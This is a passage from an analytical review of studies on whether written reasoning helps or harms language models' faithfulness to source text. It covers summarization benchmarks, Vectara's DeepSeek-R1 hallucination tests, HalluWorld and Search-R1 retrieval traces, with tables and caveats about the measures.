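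Judging answers against a source directly tests the first mechanism. In *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), models decide whether an answer is faithful to a given text. Any added information makes an answer unfaithful, but an incomplete answer can still pass. Reasoning makes the verdicts more accurate overall, but when only very few false alarms are allowed, it can make the models miss more of the unfaithful answers.

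A long trace also puts a lot of text between the source and the answer, which may make the source harder to use. In *RecaLLM* (2026), models solve a maths problem and then look up an entry in a dictionary included in their input. The researchers took cases in which the model had solved the problem correctly, stopped it just as it began the lookup, and gave it the correct key and the exact beginning of the entry. With short inputs, Llama 3.1 8B then completed the entry correctly 40.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% when it only had to do a lookup. Maths errors can't explain the difference. However, a small model from 2024 may lose track of its input more easily than a current one.

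### Summaries with more and less reasoning

Summaries are a convenient test of these effects because the document contains everything the model needs. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, varied how much GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned before summarizing. They scored the summaries on how faithful they were to the source, using two automatic measures on which higher scores are better. SummaC checks whether the document entails the sentences in the summary, and AlignScore is a model trained to judge whether the information in two texts agrees.

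Yuan and Zhang had GPT-5 summarize how-to articles, scientific papers and tables of results. As they raised its reasoning from minimal to high, two measures of the summaries' faithfulness to the source fell, AlignScore more steeply. How closely the summaries resembled human-written ones hardly changed. They call this "over-thinking" and conclude that too much reasoning weakens a summary's grounding in its source.

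The results for Gemini, at three limits on reasoning tokens, are less clear:

| | No reasoning | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, SummaC | 0.322 | 0.328 | 0.318 |
| News, AlignScore | 0.492 | 0.616 | 0.528 |
| Scientific papers, SummaC | 0.483 | 0.476 | 0.532 |
| Scientific papers, AlignScore | 0.878 | 0.976 | 0.747 |
| Tables, SummaC | 0.307 | 0.294 | 0.296 |
| Tables, AlignScore | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

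A little reasoning improved AlignScore results on all three sets. On scientific papers, the highest limit on reasoning gave the best SummaC score but the worst AlignScore, so at least one of the measures must be affected by something besides faithfulness. Yuan and Zhang used 100 documents per set and ran each setting only once, so chance could explain some of these differences.

Wording may affect the measures. Across the methods in the study, summaries that departed further from the document's wording tended to get lower SummaC scores. A model that reasons more and then paraphrases more could therefore score lower without making more errors.

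Both measures can also miss errors. One source in the study, on cutting vegetables into sticks, recommends lengths of 2–3 inches for cooking but allows longer ones for eating raw. GPT-4.1 first summarized the text in chunks, then wrote a summary that gave 2–3 inches for all sticks. A checker could easily pass this error because the figure is in the source and only the condition is missing. Another summary left out the final cutting step, an omission that doesn't necessarily lower a faithfulness score.

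People also rated some of the summaries for faithfulness, and GPT-5 got the highest score of the five systems, 4.42 out of 5. Scores from a model judge barely differed, ranging from 4.96 to 4.99. The human ratings cover GPT-5 only at its medium reasoning setting, so they don't confirm that its summaries get worse with more reasoning. They also don't show that reasoning made GPT-5 more faithful than the other four systems, which all used GPT-4.1. If GPT-5's scores do fall as it reasons more, its lead probably comes from some other difference between the models. With GPT-4.1, prompts that made the model reason, plan or revise mostly produced lower AlignScores than a plain request for a summary.

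### What DeepSeek-R1 added

The most widely cited evidence that reasoning harms source faithfulness comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. In early 2025, Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* reported unsupported content in 14.3% of R1's summaries and 3.9% of V3's. The grader was Vectara's own detector, HHEM. The company also graded the same summaries with pairs of general language models, and ran the same comparison for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and GPT-4o:

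| Grader | V3 | R1 (reasoning) | GPT-4o | o1 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM | 3.9% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 4.4% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.0% | 3.1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2.7% | 3.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

R1 did worse than V3 with every grader, but the gap shrinks from more than 10 points with HHEM to between 1 and 1.4 with the judges. For OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o, the order reverses. The test had about 1,000 articles, so these two models differ by only about five articles with the judges and about nine with HHEM.

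The graders disagree mainly about additions that are true. In one summary, R1 called *Weekly Idol* a South Korean show, which is correct but wasn't in the article. In another, it wrote "cannabis" where the article had only "plants" in an "elaborate grow house". Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* describes a check of how common this was, using 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary and passed the other's. Five people read both summaries of each article and used FaithBench's "benign" label for additions that general knowledge supports.

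| | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with unsupported content | 46 | 19 |
| Benign | 33 | 7 |
| Not benign | 13 | 12 |

In 33 of R1's 46 faulty summaries (72%), the additions were benign. The two models were almost level on more serious errors, even though the sample was probably tilted against R1. HHEM flagged 14.3% of R1's summaries overall and 3.9% of V3's. If its verdicts on the two models were independent, R1's summary would be the one flagged in about four out of five pairs where HHEM flagged only one. The sample can't be used to estimate error rates for all the articles, but it suggests that most of the gap between the two rates comes from R1 adding true statements that the source doesn't contain.

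The language models used as judges seem to have accepted these statements. A judge with a simple prompt agreed with the human verdicts on only 14% of R1's 50 summaries, while HHEM agreed on 88%. HHEM is therefore better for checking that a summary of, say, a contract adds nothing to the source, but it is a poor guide to how often R1 writes something false. Labelling an addition benign also involves judgment. Vectara treats R1's addition of "COVID-19" to its summary of an article about an unnamed disease as benign, whereas FaithBench's annotators marked a very similar addition as unwanted.

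Vectara also tested whether R1's reasoning was to blame, by putting R1's traces into V3's prompt and having V3 write the summaries. If outside facts in the traces caused the additions, V3 should have picked up some of them. Its rate went from 3.9% to 3.3% instead, a difference of about six articles that could be chance. When Vectara simply told V3 to think step by step, the rate fell to 1.5%. This comparison keeps the weights the same, so it's better evidence about reasoning than the comparison between R1 and V3, and it points the other way. (In the run with R1's traces, however, the instructions also called for a concise summary, and a shorter summary has less room for additions.)

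Ofer Mendelevitch of Vectara blamed the training that turned V3 into R1. He said in Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates more than other AI models* that a developer who trains a model to reason has to make sure it keeps its other abilities. His explanation fits the results, though Vectara has no direct evidence about R1's training.

### Vectara's newer leaderboard

In late 2025 Vectara replaced its test with a harder one that uses more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens on subjects such as law, medicine and finance. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge and limits the summary to 20% of the article's length. A commercial version of HHEM grades the summaries, and any that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations. Refusals don't count towards the rate.

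When the leaderboard launched, many well-known reasoning models did badly. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok-4 and R1 were all above 10%. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. These models are now about a year old, and the leaderboard compares different models rather than one model with reasoning on and off. The rate also includes additions that are true but break the prompt's rules, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from false statements.

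R1 does better under another grader, FaithJudge. In the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), an updated R1 had a hallucination rate of 9.8%, compared with 11.9% for the non-reasoning GPT-4.1 and 15.9% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest rates of the selected models, at 6.3% and 6.7%. Tamber and colleagues found that FaithJudge misses many benign additions, which may partly explain R1's better result. The update to R1 and the different articles could also have affected it.

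### Reading a description and predicting what comes next

Summarizing mostly requires a model to repeat what it has read, while other tasks require it to work out something the source doesn't state. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) tested both by describing small artificial worlds in text and asking models about them. Because a program runs each world, the right answer to every question is known, and any answer that is false in that world counts as a hallucination.

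The simplest worlds are grids with objects, doors, fire and floods. Some questions are about things the description states directly, such as whether a key is present. Others require a prediction, such as which squares will still be passable after the water rises. Similarly, a chess question may be about whether a piece is defended or whether a hypothetical move would give check. Liu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 with reasoning off and on. The table shows the models' error rates.

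| | Sonnet 4.6, off → on | Opus 4.6, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, directly observed facts | 2.8% → 1.1% | 3.7% → 1.7% |
| Grid, earlier observations | 5.0% → 6.2% | 3.8% → 3.8% |
| Grid, what happens next | 19.7% → 24.0% | 20.1% → 25.2% |
| Chess, current position | 33.3% → 10.7% | 28.0% → 22.7% |
| Chess, after a hypothetical move | 49.0% → 44.0% | 50.0% → 48.0% |
| Chess, moves remembered without a board | 31.3% → 8.3% | 29.2% → 2.1% |

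In the grid worlds, reasoning cut errors about observed facts by more than half but raised errors about what would happen next by four to five points. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that a trace helps with observed facts because the model can find them by reading carefully. They suggest that predictions get worse because the model has to imagine a series of later states, and a longer trace gives it more chances to make up a plausible but false state.

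The chess results count against a general version of this hypothesis, because working out the position after a move also means imagining a later state, and reasoning reduced errors there. The improvement was small for the two Claude models, but GPT-5.5's error rate on these questions fell from 43% to 1%. Perhaps reasoning helps with predictions when the model knows the rules well, as it does in chess, but not when it has just read about how a flood spreads. Liu and colleagues' program records every true state, so they could test the hypothesis directly by finding the first false state in each trace and checking whether the wrong answer follows from it.

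The increase in the grid worlds may also depend on a few levels. Only nine of the 33 levels were designed to test predictions, and results varied widely between them. Both Claude models made no errors on one flood level where o3 was wrong 43.3% of the time. On a level that combined flood and fire, Sonnet 4.6 was wrong 56.1% of the time. The two Claude models changed in the same direction, but they answered the same questions and probably had similar training, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems.

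More text in the source didn't always help. In one level, Opus 4.6's error rate rose from 28.4% to 42.0% when an accurate notice board explained the rules. In other levels the notices were false or out of date, and models often believed them over what they could observe. Liu and colleagues conclude that models trust written statements too much.

The third set of questions is closest to ordinary work. Each comes with a long log of commands and output from a software task, and many test whether the model uses the latest value in the log instead of an outdated one, much like choosing between the two notices about the Kell Bridge. Reasoning clearly improved accuracy on this set, from 79.2% to 86.2% for Sonnet 4.6 at its highest setting and from 86.4% to about 95% for GPT-5.5. Sonnet improved on every type of question, including predictions.

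GPT-5.5 was less consistent on questions the log couldn't answer, where the right response was to say that nobody could tell. It did worse on these questions at low, medium and extra-high effort than without reasoning, and better only at high effort. So reasoning can make a model overconfident even when it has the source, as it often does when the model answers from memory.

### From the retrieved text to the answer

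When a model searches while it reasons, it receives the source in pieces, and errors can enter at each link between one step and the next. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) measured three of these links in models that other teams had trained to search by rewarding only correct final answers. The table shows how each link should work when a model is asked where the Kell Bridge's designer was born. It also gives the scores of two models, Search-R1 and ReSearch, on HotpotQA, where a score of 1 would mean that the link worked every time.

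| Link | In the example | Search-R1 | ReSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved text to thought | The page names Ada Brandt as the designer, and the model writes that down. | 0.564 | 0.586 |
| Thought to search | The model needs Brandt's birthplace and searches for it. | 0.817 | 0.808 |
| Thought to answer | The model writes down the birthplace and gives it as the answer. | 0.774 | 0.912 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the first two links, and a program scored the third by checking whether the answer appeared in the last thought. The first link was the weakest. The model properly used the text it had just retrieved in only a little more than half of its thoughts.

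The judge fails a thought on this link if it ignores the retrieved text, even if the model invented nothing. One version of Search-R1, whose training also rewarded it for using the right format, scored 0.236 because it often went straight to its next search without commenting on what it had found. Yet it answered 43.6% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 43.3% for the ordinary version. The model may have used the text without writing about it. These scores therefore measure whether the written reasoning agrees with the retrieved text, which is source faithfulness applied to the trace, and don't establish what determined the answer.

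Zhou and colleagues then retrained Search-R1's starting model with a reward for keeping to the text:

reward = E + 0.05 × S + 0.02 × A

E rewards a correct final answer, S rewards thoughts that make proper use of the retrieved text, and A rewards an answer that appears in the last thought. The experiments tested S and A separately and together, but left out the link from thought to search because it was already fairly strong. Using only E and S gave the best accuracy. Averaged over seven sets of questions, the score on the first link rose from 0.608 to 0.697 and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. The gain in accuracy is small, but three repeated runs also scored above 43.1%, with results between 44.2% and 44.6%.

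The improvement in faithfulness is harder to interpret because the same small model supplied the reward in training and the score afterwards, so Search-R1 may partly have learned to write traces that model scores highly. The small model agreed with a human verdict on 91% of 100 examples, but those traces came from before the new training. On 2Wiki, one of the sets that require several facts, the score barely rose, from 0.349 to 0.354.

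The timing of the extra reward also mattered. In the successful version, it started only after the first pass through the training questions. When Zhou and colleagues applied it from the beginning, the model stuck even more closely to its sources, with faithfulness rising to 0.766, but accuracy stayed at 43.3%. They think the early reward kept the model from trying different ways to search.

### Reasoning and sources in one experiment

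None of these comparisons establishes whether reasoning does more good with a source than without one. That takes an experiment with all four combinations, in which the difference of interest is

(accuracy with source and reasoning − accuracy with source alone) − (accuracy with reasoning alone − accuracy with neither)

The effect of reasoning with a source, minus its effect without one, is positive when reasoning helps more, or harms less, with the source. ReAct's published scores give small positive differences of 1.0 point on HotpotQA and 2.8 points on Fever. HALLUHARD tested only three of the four combinations (with and without reasoning, with and without a source), so this difference can't be calculated from its results.

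Zhou and colleagues reprint another set of results that roughly covers all four. It comes from the team that built Search-R1 and gives the average share of exactly matching answers on the same seven sets of questions:

| | Answer at once | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 18.1% | 10.6% |
| Source | 30.4% | 23.9% |

Reasoning lowered the score by 7.5 points without a source and by 6.5 with one, so the source helped about equally with or without reasoning. But the two runs with a source also differed in their searches, since the run without reasoning searched only once and the other searched between reasoning steps. Exact matching may also have lowered the scores of the runs with reasoning, because it marks a correct answer wrong if it's written as a full sentence.

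Results on Bamboogle, a small set of questions that require several facts, differ from the averages. Reasoning raised the score from 12.0% to 23.2% without a source, but only from 20.8% to 22.4% with one. On such questions, the trace and the source may partly serve the same purpose by adding the connecting fact to the model's input.

Neither experiment graded support separately from truth in all four combinations. HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* gives each model two scores, one for factual accuracy and one for keeping to the input and the instructions. GPT-5 scored 72 for factual accuracy in its thinking mode and 68 in its automatic mode, which adjusts the amount of reasoning. It scored 100 on the second measure in both modes, so that part of the test was too easy to show whether reasoning affects how closely GPT-5 keeps to a source.
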